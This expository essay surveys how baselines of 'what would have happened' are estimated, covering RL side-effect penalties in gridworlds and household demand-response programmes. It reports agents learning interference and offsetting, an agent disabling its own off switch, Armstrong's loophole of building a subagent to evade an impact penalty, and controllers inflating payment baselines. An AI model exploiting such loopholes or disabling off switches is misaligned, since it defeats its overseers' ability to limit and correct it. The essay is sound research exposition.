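In a weather model, the designer knows which variables the agent cannot affect, but in a large piece of software there may be nobody who knows. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, have worked for years on identifying such variables, mostly so that agents can learn faster by ignoring them.

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the basic justification. If the reward is the sum of one term that depends only on exogenous variables and another that covers the rest, the Bellman equation separates into two, and any policy optimal for the second term alone is optimal for the whole problem. For example, if the weather changes a café's takings by an amount that no decision can alter, the manager can subtract that amount before judging a new menu.

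*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) considers a learner that does not know which variables its actions can affect. It assumes that only a few of many variables respond to the agent and that the rest, the exogenous ones, do not affect the reward. The second assumption excludes the car in the rain, because the driver cannot control the rain but should slow down for it.

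Methods that discover the split tend to lose such variables. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) explains why. A method that keeps only what the agent can affect drops the rain, and so does one that keeps only what the agent can predict, if the rain comes and goes at random. Only the reward gives a method a signal for distinguishing the rain from irrelevant background flicker. The loss is worse for a baseline, which is supposed to describe changes outside the agent's control whether or not they affect the reward. For example, a scheduling agent's baseline has to include other people's appointments even if they don't affect the agent's reward.

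Records alone can also make a variable the agent doesn't affect look like one it does, and more records of the same kind don't help. A heating controller switches on when it is cold, and people wear coats when it is cold, so the switching is correlated with coats even though it doesn't affect them. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, prove that a variable of this kind can be more closely associated with an agent's actions than one the agent does affect.

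They address this by having the agent act at random for a while. Random actions cannot depend on the temperature, so any link between the actions and coats disappears, while real effects remain. They record 80 runs of 200 steps under a simple preset policy and another 80 under random actions. For each variable, they measure how much it typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps. They then use a statistical test, corrected for the number of tests, to find the variables that change differently in the two sets of runs.

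Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots in 12 settings with up to 100 irrelevant variables. In 11 of them, agents that saw only the selected variables did as well as agents given the right ones from the start. In the hardest version of a running task, an agent that saw every variable scored 63, an agent that saw the selected variables scored 436, and an agent given the right ones scored 472. Selecting variables by their statistical association with the actions gave a score of 33.

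The test would also detect the readers of the chat channel, as long as they reacted within ten steps, because it counts everything downstream of the agent's actions as under the agent's influence. This makes it a useful check on a split drawn by hand. But it requires 32,000 steps of probing, during which the causal structure must not change and random actions must be safe. Both conditions are easy to meet in a simulator, but a company would not let an agent post 16,000 random messages for this test.

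### Learning drift by doing nothing

Liu and colleagues identify which variables an agent affects, but a baseline also requires knowing how those variables would have changed without the agent. The obvious way to find out is for the agent to stop acting and observe them.

Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, build a learning method on this idea. They borrow the distinction from biology. An animal feels much the same thing on its skin whether it shakes a branch itself or the wind does. Their agents have to tell the two causes apart without labelled examples.

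They train a neural network f(x, a) to predict how much the observation x will change after action a. One of the actions, written ∅, is a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing. The network's prediction for it, f(x, ∅), is the external change. The agent's own effect is the rest:

effect of a = f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

The training data contain only total changes, so the external part appears by itself only when the agent does nothing. The network learns the external part from those cases and extrapolates to cases where the agent acts.

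Wilkins and Stathis test the method in three environments. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and the no-op applies no force. The network correctly attributes gravity to the outside world. An earlier walking robot learned on flat ground to predict the effects of its movements, but it counted gravity's pull among those effects. Wilkins and Stathis point out that this robot would lose its balance on Mars.

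In the Atari game Freeway, the agent moves a chicken across a road full of cars, with only the screen image as input. The network attributes the changes around the chicken to the agent and the cars' movement to the environment, although nobody labeled the chicken's pixels.

In the third environment, Artificial Ape, the agent turns its head in a three-dimensional scene with moving cubes while standing on a platform that also turns at random. When the head and platform turn in opposite directions, the view hardly changes, yet the network still recovers both turns. The platform's colour helps by signalling which way the platform is about to turn. Similarly, a deployed agent that holds something steady against drift has a large effect that doesn't show up in the total change.

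The method covers only one step at a time. In Cartpole, speed the cart gained from an earlier push counts as external at the next step, just as Todorov's point mass coasts without penalty. Wilkins and Stathis suggest following an action with a series of no-ops in the model to see its longer effects, but leave this for future work. They also train the network to predict the average change, but a KL penalty needs more than the average. A wind that is equally likely to blow left or right with the same force has an average effect of zero, as does no wind, but the two give very different passive dynamics.

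Researchers disagree about whether doing nothing is a valid comparison. Corcoll and Vicente, who proposed a related measure in 2020, objected that doing nothing also affects what the agent observes. Wilkins and Stathis call this a "conceptual oversight". In their view, whatever happens after a no-op is by definition the environment's doing. This definition works in a video game, where the no-op means that nobody touches the controls, but elsewhere it doesn't determine which action counts as the no-op. For a car on a motorway, the no-op could mean releasing the pedals, holding the present speed, or handing the wheel to a human, and each gives a different baseline.

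Their method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that from a given observation the outside world would change in the same way whatever the agent did. The assumption holds in Freeway, where the cars do not brake for the chicken, but it would fail on a real road because drivers would brake.

### Replaying the same luck

An agent may be able to learn what would have happened if it had stopped, without actually stopping. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train "counterfactual world models", which start from what really happened and change only the action. An ordinary world model simulates each future from scratch, so when it compares two actions, the outcomes differ partly through luck.

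Kim and colleagues write the next state as f(x, a, u), where u is all the randomness in the environment. In their simplest test, the agent sees a number c and picks a number a, the environment adds a random number u, and the reward is higher the closer a + u is to c. Suppose c is 3, the agent picks 5 and the result is 9. Then u was 4, so if the agent had picked 3, the result would have been 7. The agent learns what its choice contributed on this occasion without needing to know what values u usually takes.

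In another test, many such agents share one reward, which depends on the sum of their errors. For each agent, the others are part of u. An ordinary model has to predict what all the others will do, while a counterfactual model can take their actual contribution as given. Kim and colleagues find that the counterfactual model stays easier to learn even with many other agents. They also prove that it has the advantage in the worst case when the randomness is complex enough, or large enough compared with the effects of the action.

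In these tests the model trains on pairs of outcomes with the same randomness but different actions, which only a simulator can supply. The test on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds, uses ordinary recordings instead. An image-generating model is trained on the game. The method then finds the random input that would have made this model produce the frame that really followed, and runs the model again with that input and a different action. In the new frame, the cacti and birds mostly stay where they were.

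Agents trained with this model hit 3.77% of obstacles, compared with 7.89% for agents trained with an ordinary world model. These are averages over fifteen training runs. The ordinary model's results have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the gap.

Kim and colleagues use the method to train better policies, not to penalize side effects. But if the alternative action is a no-op, the same model gives a baseline for each event as it happens, and that baseline automatically includes any drift that shows up in the observed events.

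One obstacle to using it this way is that different models of the randomness can fit the same data and still disagree about individual events. Suppose a coin is fair whether or not the agent presses a button. The button might do nothing, or it might turn every head into a tail and every tail into a head, and we couldn't tell which from any record of tosses. Kim and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does not bias the training of a policy, but it does matter to someone who asks whether the agent caused a particular loss. A KL penalty avoids the problem because it depends only on the probabilities.

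The other obstacle is that the randomness must not depend on the agent's policy. The function f can include a driver who brakes when a delivery robot pulls out, but not drivers who have learned over several months that the robot always gives way and now cut in front of it. Replaying today's traffic without the robot would keep the habits drivers formed in response to it.

### When idling fails as a measurement

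When the agent's effects can be cleanly separated from nature's, the agent can learn nature's part without idling. It can observe the wind on every trip, whichever road it takes. It needs to idle only to learn how the things it does affect would behave without it, and idling may be impractical in those cases.

The harm from idling depends mostly on whether the agent can catch up afterwards. If the owner of Todorov's wearing machine skips repairs for one step, the machine's condition worsens by about three places. This adds 0.06 to the next running cost, and the owner can buy the missed repairs a step later. In Cartpole, no push will bring the pole back once it has fallen too far, so an agent that must keep it up can idle only when the pole is nearly upright and still. The agent then has to extrapolate from these easy cases to estimate what happens at steeper angles, where its pushes matter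 most.

Idling also fails as a baseline when other people or programs react to it. If a customer-service agent stops answering for an hour, customers telephone instead, a colleague steps in, and another bot may pick up the queue. The records of that hour show how everyone copes with an unexpected silence. If the company had never deployed the agent, it would have staffed the telephones, and customers would have known to call. A silence of several months might give everyone time to adjust, but by then prices, products and customers would have changed as well.

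## Conveyor belts in gridworlds: comparing with an agent that does nothing

In a simulator, an idle agent does no harm and provokes no reaction. Researchers can run a scene with the agent acting, reset it, and run it again with the agent standing still. Research on side effects relies heavily on this comparison. In this literature, a side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require.

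Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room. Its reward covers only the box, so, like the scheduling agent, it has no reason to spare anything else, such as a vase in its path. A ban on all irreversible changes would be too strict, because an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. The team therefore subtracts a penalty from the task reward:

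task reward − β · d(x_t; b_t)

Here x_t is the actual state at step t, b_t is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot would save by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, built two small worlds to show how much the choice of b_t matters.

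### A dish of sushi and a vase

Both are gridworlds, in which the agent moves one square at a time or stays put (the no-op). Each contains a conveyor belt that moves its load one square to the right after every action, including a no-op.

In the Sushi world, the belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, who eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, and it should leave the dish alone.

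In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent should then leave the vase where it is for the rest of the 20-step episode.

The belt's movement is part of the passive dynamics in both worlds. In the first, people want what happens when the belt is left alone, while in the second the agent's task is to prevent it.

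### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Once the human has eaten the dish, nobody can restore the conditions in which it existed, so the agent incurs a penalty for something the human did. It can avoid much of this penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is the kind of behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call interference. This happens because the baseline is never updated, which also gives the idle agent an incentive to push a drifted coin back to 50% heads. The baseline works in the Vase world only because the vase starts out intact and the task is to keep it that way.

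The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken only no-ops from the start. The human eats the dish in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks there, so an agent that rescues it incurs a penalty at every later step while the vase stays whole. Once the agent has collected its 50 points, its best move is to put the vase back on the belt and let it break, which is called offsetting.

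The stepwise inaction baseline, which comes from work by Alexander Turner and others, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent gets only one penalty for moving the vase, at the step that earns the reward. After that, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so putting it back would add another penalty. Todorov's passive dynamics p(x′|x) are also stepwise, because they start from the present state.

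| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Rescues the vase and leaves it |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase and leaves it |

### Relative reachability

The table also depends on how d measures the gap. A simple measure is the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state. However, this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred more without further penalty. The team's alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach later:

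d(x_t; b_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(b_t, y) − R(x_t, y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. R(x, y) is the reachability of y from x. In a world without randomness, it equals γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, or zero if there is no route. With γ = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.95. Cutting off that state would reduce its reachability by 0.95, while moving it five steps farther away would reduce it by about 0.05. States that have become easier to reach do not count.

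In this formula, offsetting comes from discounting reachability by distance. Suppose the vase has already broken in the inaction baseline, but in the actual world the agent would need four more steps to put it back and let it fall. Every state with a broken vase is then four steps further away than in the baseline, which lowers its reachability by up to 0.04. The loss is small, but the agent has nothing else to gain in the remaining steps, so it puts the vase back. With γ = 1, distance does not matter, so this loss disappears and the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

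A related measure, attainable utility, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. It finds how much the agent's best achievable score on each function has changed, up or down, and averages the sizes of those changes.

### What the experiments found

The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the team averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour, and 0 means interference or offsetting. The penalty here is relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

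| Penalty | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting-state baseline | 0 | Good |
| Inaction baseline | Close to 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Close to 1 | Good |

Agents without a penalty did well in both belt worlds, so these worlds mainly show the harm a badly chosen baseline can do. The evidence that a penalty helps comes from a third world, but nothing in that world moves by itself. The shortest path to the goal there pushes a box permanently into a corner. An agent without a penalty scored 0, while relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

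For each penalty, the team tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. A poor choice of weight therefore doesn't explain the failures. In the Sushi world both routes take equally long, and in the Vase world the agent has time to spare, so even a tiny penalty decides what it does. The successes are less conclusive, because designers of a deployed agent have no hidden score to tune against.

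In a fourth world, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it also counted gained options.

### Effects that arrive late

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. When it later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had taken a no-op at that step. The coasting of Todorov's point mass is another delayed effect.

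Krakovna and colleagues handle this with inaction rollouts. They simulate a series of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compare the two, giving less weight to later steps. The vase breaks in the first series but not in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

Two years later, the team described a case that rollouts still handle badly. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A rollout penalizes the agent for opening the door, because the door would stay open if the agent then did nothing. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door a moment later. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the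 agent gains nothing by preventing it.

The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the door never opens if the agent does nothing. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a desirable one. The agent leaves the door open if the baseline removes every incentive for offsetting, but may put the rescued vase back on the belt if the baseline allows offsetting.

The 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode. Its method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, but gives credit for a task only if an idle reference agent could also complete it. The agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the agent took the sushi off 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

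The task reward then has to prevent unwanted offsetting. For example, the agent could earn points for every step the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this is enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects, and some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning points after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem. They also object that inaction rollouts simulate the agent doing nothing after its action, so an agent that jumps in the simulation cannot plan its landing.

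### Robots that build robots

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, found a different weakness. A stepwise penalty is zero whenever the agent takes a no-op. In his series of posts *Subagents and impact measures*, he examines how an agent could exploit this by building a second robot, a subagent, and standing still while the subagent does the work.

The fullest version, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses a gridworld where the parts of a robot lie next to the agent. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could reach a red button. The agent builds the robot and programs it to wait for two turns, then act without restriction. While the robot waits, the agent could reach the button as quickly as before, so building the robot brings no penalty. After that, the agent takes only no-ops, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the robot does.

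Rollouts do not necessarily help. The agent can program the robot to behave well as long as the agent follows the policy that the rollouts assume, and to act without restriction otherwise. This fails if the rollouts assume no-ops and the agent actually takes no-ops, because the robot then cannot tell the simulated situation from the real one. The stepwise baseline effectively becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the robot.

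A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in the series, wrote that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, designers can choose auxiliary rewards that any active subagent is bound to trigger, so that building one is penalized. Armstrong replied there that this penalty would also have to be larger than the penalty for doing the task in a safer way. An agent that is penalized once for building a robot and never afterwards may incur a smaller total penalty by building it. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters.

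Todorov's control cost has the same loophole. Suppose an agent can launch a program that had a one-in-a-million chance of starting by itself. The control cost of launching it is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Everything the program does afterwards is part of the passive dynamics and adds no control cost.

The inaction baseline works better if the penalty measures changes in the world itself, because the robot's actions then count as much as the agent's. But relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent could do, and a robot can go to places that the agent would be penalized for entering.

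Armstrong's more general objection is that an agent can reduce such a penalty by limiting its own future options. In the gridworld, the short route to the goal passes near the red button, and being near the button counts as having the power to press it. If the agent first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the short route without a penalty. This doesn't interfere with its goal, which never involved pressing the button. Armstrong calls this time inconsistency, because the agent has reason to bind its future self even though its goal has not changed. One commenter replied that such self-restraint can be welcome if the agent then gains power only in a narrow, specialized way. A KL penalty does not have this particular problem, because it depends on the probabilities of what happens and not on what the agent could have done.

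### A defined no-op and a perfect replay

In the gridworlds, a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Outside them, someone has to decide what doing nothing means, and the 2020 paper leaves this question to future work. The 2018 paper discusses a car on a winding road, where a no-op soon leads to a crash. Since the crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but the team notes that such a default is hard to define for all tasks at once. Starting the baseline earlier does not always help either, since, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

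The open questions in Krakovna's slides, *Measuring side effects*, include "How to define inaction outside toy environments?" and how well, "if at all", any of these methods would work for a highly general AI system in the real world.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative proposed by Kosoy, which compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. This avoids the crash, but the baseline then depends on what the human would do, which may change over time.

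The experiments also require a prediction of what would have happened after a no-op. In 2018 the team used a perfect model of each world and estimated reachability as if the world contained no randomness. In 2020 the agents learned the outcomes of no-ops from experience. In states where they had not yet tried one, the default prediction was that nothing would change, which is wrong for an object on a moving belt. Still, the results in these small worlds were similar to those with an exact model.

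The 2020 paper's proof that its method avoids interference covers only worlds without randomness. To show what goes wrong in other worlds, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a human who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the human break it on those occasions, but should not break it itself on the others. To know which case it is in, the agent needs a baseline that replays the same randomness. The team does not see how to do this outside a simulator.

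Comparing probabilities requires no replay, but it can miss who caused an outcome. If the penalty covers only the state of the vase, an agent that keeps the human out and breaks the vase itself 10% of the time has a KL divergence of zero, even though it caused every breakage.

Recent work tries to reconstruct the randomness from what happened. *WhatIf* (2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind relies on a correct causal simulator. Kim and colleagues' learned models led to policies as good as those trained with true counterfactuals, but the test was simple and its rules stayed the same.

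### Tests in richer worlds

In the years since the belt experiments, researchers have tested similar penalties in much larger simulated worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent has to create or remove patterns without disturbing green ones that don't affect its reward. Some levels contain spawners, which produce new cells at random.

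Small differences can grow quickly in such a world, so a single idle run is a poor baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley instead take 1,000 successive states from the end of an idle run and another 1,000 from the end of the agent's run, then compare how often each kind of cell occupies each location. In worlds with randomness, even two idle runs differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. They use this comparison only to test agents, and call the choice of a baseline for training "very much an unsolved problem".

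Lindner and colleagues explain why chaotic environments make training difficult. If every action changes countless details, a strong impact penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one allows real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual sequences of events, and knew of no impact penalty that did so. Todorov's control cost compares probabilities this way, but one step at a time.

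In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents in SafeLife with a stepwise attainable-utility penalty. A neural network estimated how well the agent could do on a single auxiliary reward after each action and after a no-op, and the penalty was the difference between the two estimates. This method requires no replay. The table compares their agent with one trained without a penalty.

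| SafeLife task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty for any change from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than attainable utility in the second and third tasks, where nothing changes at random. With spawners, however, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. The sushi dish example showed the same weakness in a world with dozens of states instead of billions. They tested their agents on the same levels they had trained them on, so the results are only weak evidence of how the agents would behave in unfamiliar surroundings.

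Researchers still use these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for much the same reasons as the 2018 paper. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of an attainable-utility penalty while the agent runs, with guarantees on how often violations occur. Other researchers now test whether language models cause side effects when they use software tools.

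### A belt that changes speed

SafeLife's spawners are random, but its rules don't change, and neither does the speed of the belt in the earlier worlds. Suppose the restaurant doubles the speed of its belt and nobody updates the simulator. A dish six squares from the end now reaches the human after three steps, but in the simulation it still takes six. Between those two times, an agent with the inaction baseline incurs a penalty because the dish is gone. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the human gets it, so the inaction baseline now causes the interference it was supposed to prevent.

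The stepwise baseline limits the error by restarting from the real state at every step, so it is wrong about only one movement of the belt at a time. But the human still eats the dish one step sooner than the baseline predicts, and the agent receives a penalty for that step.

An agent that learns the outcomes of no-ops from experience, as in the 2020 experiments, would eventually adjust to the belt's new speed. But those agents trained for at least 50,000 episodes, so if they weighted every no-op equally, records of the slow belt would outnumber records of the fast one for a long time.

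## Household electricity: estimating what people would have used

Researchers can't rerun an evening in a real town with the agent inactive, as they can with a gridworld. Power companies have dealt with this problem for years, because they often need to know how much electricity their customers would have used if the company had not intervened.

Electricity companies adjust household demand because supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, while wind and solar power vary with the weather. Pool pumps, water heaters and air conditioners can usually run a little earlier or later without anyone noticing. A company can control these appliances directly or pay customers to use less at busy times. Both approaches need a description of normal use, but they get it in different ways.

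### Tilting a million pool pumps

*Ancillary Service to the Grid Using Intelligent Deferrable Loads* (Meyn, Barooah and colleagues, 2014) applies Todorov's framework to the pumps that filter swimming pools. A pump's state x records whether it is on or off and for how long. The passive dynamics p(x′|x) give the chance that the pump switches in the next half hour. This chance rises the longer the pump has stayed on or off.

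The grid operator broadcasts a single number, ζ, to all the pumps. Each pump then follows the rule that maximizes ζ times the share of time it runs, minus the KL divergence from its normal behaviour:

u∗(x′|x) = exp(ζ U(x)) p(x′|x) v(x′) / (λ v(x))

U(x) is 1 if the pump is running and 0 otherwise. The function v serves as Todorov's desirability, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. When ζ is zero, the pump behaves normally. A positive ζ makes it more likely to run, and a negative ζ makes it less likely.

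With many pumps, a small change in each pump's chance of starting can noticeably change total demand. Suppose an idle pump has a 5% chance of starting in the next half hour, and the signal multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chance rises to 7.3%, a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the uncontrolled behavior. Among 500,000 idle pumps, about 11,600 more will start, adding about 12 megawatts if each uses one kilowatt. The randomness also keeps the pumps from all switching at once and causing a spike in demand.

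Meyn and colleagues simulated a million pool pumps that normally run for 12 hours a day and together draw an average of 500 megawatts. By adjusting the signal ζ, the operator made total demand follow a target that rose and fell by as much as 400 megawatts around this average. The average pool still got close to its normal hours of cleaning, but individual totals over four days roughly followed a bell curve, so some pools got too little cleaning and others too much. The team suggests letting a pump ignore the signal if its pool gets too little or too much cleaning for several days. In early tests, this hardly affected total demand.

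*Stochastic and Distributionally Robust Load Ensemble Control* (2019) interprets the KL term as the customers' discomfort. This is only roughly right, because a pump that runs at an unusual hour may bother nobody, and a series of fairly ordinary switches can still leave a pool dirty.

### Where the normal behaviour comes from

The pumps' passive dynamics, p, are partly invented. Most owners set their pump to run for a fixed number of hours, so an accurate p would assign zero probability to switching at any other time. Meyn and colleagues therefore add randomness to the schedule.

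*Kullback-Leibler-Quadratic Optimal Control* (Cammardella, Bušić and Meyn, 2020) does the same for water heaters. A real thermostat switches at fixed temperatures, but the model's thermostat often switches at random before the water reaches them. The rest of the model, heat loss and the household's use of hot water, comes from recorded data. The tilt applies only to the switch, because heat loss and hot water use count as part of nature, as the weather does for a driver. *Distributed Randomized Control for Demand Dispatch* (Bušić and Meyn, 2016) treats the temperature of an air-conditioned room the same way.

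Cammardella and colleagues add a penalty for missing the target to the KL cost:

KL cost + (κ/2) × (average power − target)²

A larger κ makes the heaters follow the target more closely. When they could not meet the target within their temperature limits, demand followed it only as far as those limits allowed.

They also tested what happens when the model of nature is wrong, using refrigerators whose doors open at random. When the openings had little effect, a controller that ignored them did almost as well as one that knew about them. When the openings had a large effect, its results stayed close for only about half an hour, which suggests recalculating often.

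*Moment Constrained Optimal Transport for Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Le Corre, Cardinal and Bušić, 2025) does this for 2,000 simulated water heaters. A plan made once for the whole day gradually misses its target because households do not draw hot water as predicted, but a new plan every ten minutes, based on the actual temperatures, stays close to the target. The paper's method replaces the KL control cost with a fixed penalty for each heater whose operation the controller changes at all during the day. In a comparison using heaters of different sizes, its tracking error was 0.11 after 8 seconds of computing, against 0.20 after 107 seconds for the most detailed version of the KL method.

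Frequent replanning keeps demand on target, but it does not show how much electricity people would have used if nobody had controlled their heaters. A company that pays customers for the reduction needs to know this.

### The customer baseline

In demand-response programmes, customers earn money by using less electricity during an "event", usually a few hours of high demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, quotes US regulations that define demand response as a reduction by customers "from their expected consumption". This expected consumption is called the customer baseline.

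*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) describes a standard way to calculate it, the 10/10 method. The company averages the customer's use during the same hours on ten similar recent days without events. It then adjusts the result for conditions on the day, such as the weather, by looking at the couple of hours before the event:

baseline = b_c × (q_p / b_p)

Here b_c is the ten-day average for the event hours, b_p is the ten-day average for the hours just before, and q_p is what the customer used in those earlier hours on the event day. The payment is the baseline minus actual use, multiplied by a fixed rate.

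Suppose a household normally uses 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between 3 and 5 p.m. and 8 kWh between 5 and 9 p.m. On a hot event day, it uses 3.3 kWh in the first period. The adjustment factor is therefore 1.1, and the baseline for the evening is 8.8 kWh. If the household then uses 6.8 kWh, the company credits it with a reduction of 2 kWh. At $0.50 per kWh, it earns $1. Without the adjustment, the credit would be 1.2 kWh.

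Such estimates are rough for a single home. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) treats a ten-day average as an unbiased estimate with considerable variance. It also splits the measured reduction into a real part and a "virtual" part, which is the error in the baseline.

The errors do not cancel out if the programme pays for reductions but does not charge for increases. Suppose a household's evening use varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 kWh. The difference between its ten-day average and its use on one evening then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 kWh. Because only apparent reductions count, a household that changes nothing will earn credit for an average of 0.8 kWh per event, or a tenth of its normal use.

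### Solar panels, electric cars and clever thermostats

New equipment makes this worse. Suppose the household buys an electric car and charges it with 28 kWh on three evenings out of ten. Its ten-day average rises by 8.4 kWh, so it appears to have saved 8.4 kWh on each evening without charging and used an extra 19.6 kWh on each evening with charging. The average error is still zero, but a programme that ignores increases would credit the household with an average of 5.9 kWh per event for doing nothing. In the first weeks after the purchase, the ten-day average also includes days before the household had the car.

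The adjustment for conditions on the day can fail for homes with rooftop solar panels. If the panels normally cover most of the afternoon's use, a home may draw only 0.5 kWh from the grid between 3 and 5 p.m. Clouds could raise this to 1.5 kWh. The adjustment factor would then be 3, even though the household uses no more electricity than usual after sunset. Programmes can cap the adjustment at, for example, 20%, but the baseline would still be 20% too high.

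Automated thermostats cause a similar error when they work as intended. Cammardella and colleagues note that water heaters reduce peaks more effectively if they have warning and can heat their tanks in advance. The electricity used for this early heating looks like high demand, so the adjustment raises the baseline.

*Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) estimates the baseline for a trial of remote control for heat pumps and electric cars. It starts from the total load measured on a given day and replaces each charging session that the controller changed with the same session under uncontrolled charging. It then replaces the meter readings of households with a control device with their readings from the most similar other day. Comparing either the weather or the electricity use of households outside the trial can identify this day. The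 second method picks up changes that affect everyone, whether or not the weather explains them.

### Raising the baseline on purpose

The household in the example can also inflate its baseline by running its air conditioner harder between 3 and 5 p.m. If this raises its use in those hours from 3.3 to 3.6 kWh, the adjustment factor rises to 1.2 and the baseline to 9.6 kWh. At a retail price of $0.15 per kWh, the extra electricity costs less than 5 cents and adds 40 cents to the payment. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* concludes that every customer will raise its earlier use by the maximum the programme allows, which is 20% in the paper's example.

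Some programmes average only the few recent days with the highest use, a method that *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) calls "HighXofY". A customer can then inflate the average by raising its use on only those few days.

This used to take effort, but a battery controller can do it automatically. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines*, Ellman and Xiao (2019) simulated a year in a Honolulu home with solar panels and two large batteries. The controller was designed only to minimize the household's net cost. Events could occur between 5 and 9 p.m., and the programme paid a monthly amount for each kilowatt (kW) of average reduction. The table shows average use in those hours, where a negative number means the home supplied power to the grid.

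| Monthly payment per kW | Use on baseline days (kW) | Use during events (kW) | Measured reduction (kW) | Share due to a higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| $2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 66% |
| $10 | 4.8 | −1.7 | 6.4 | 73% |

Without the programme, the batteries covered nearly all the evening's use, so there was little left to reduce. With it, the controller let the home draw more from the grid on ordinary evenings. At the higher rate, the home drew about 19 kWh in those four hours, although it used only about 27 kWh in a whole day, so the controller was evidently charging the batteries then. The programme did reduce demand during events, but it increased evening demand on other days by more. Ellman and Xiao note that the owner of such a system might not know it was doing this.

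### Two American cases

A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, did something similar on a larger scale. The mill generated some of its own electricity and bought the rest. It joined a programme in which ISO New England, the region's grid operator, paid for reductions in demand below a baseline set over five days. According to FERC's March 2013 order approving a settlement, the agency's investigators concluded that the mill had cut its own generation by about 30 to 40 megawatts during those five days, so it bought more from the grid than usual. When it later ran its generators normally, it appeared to have reduced its demand.

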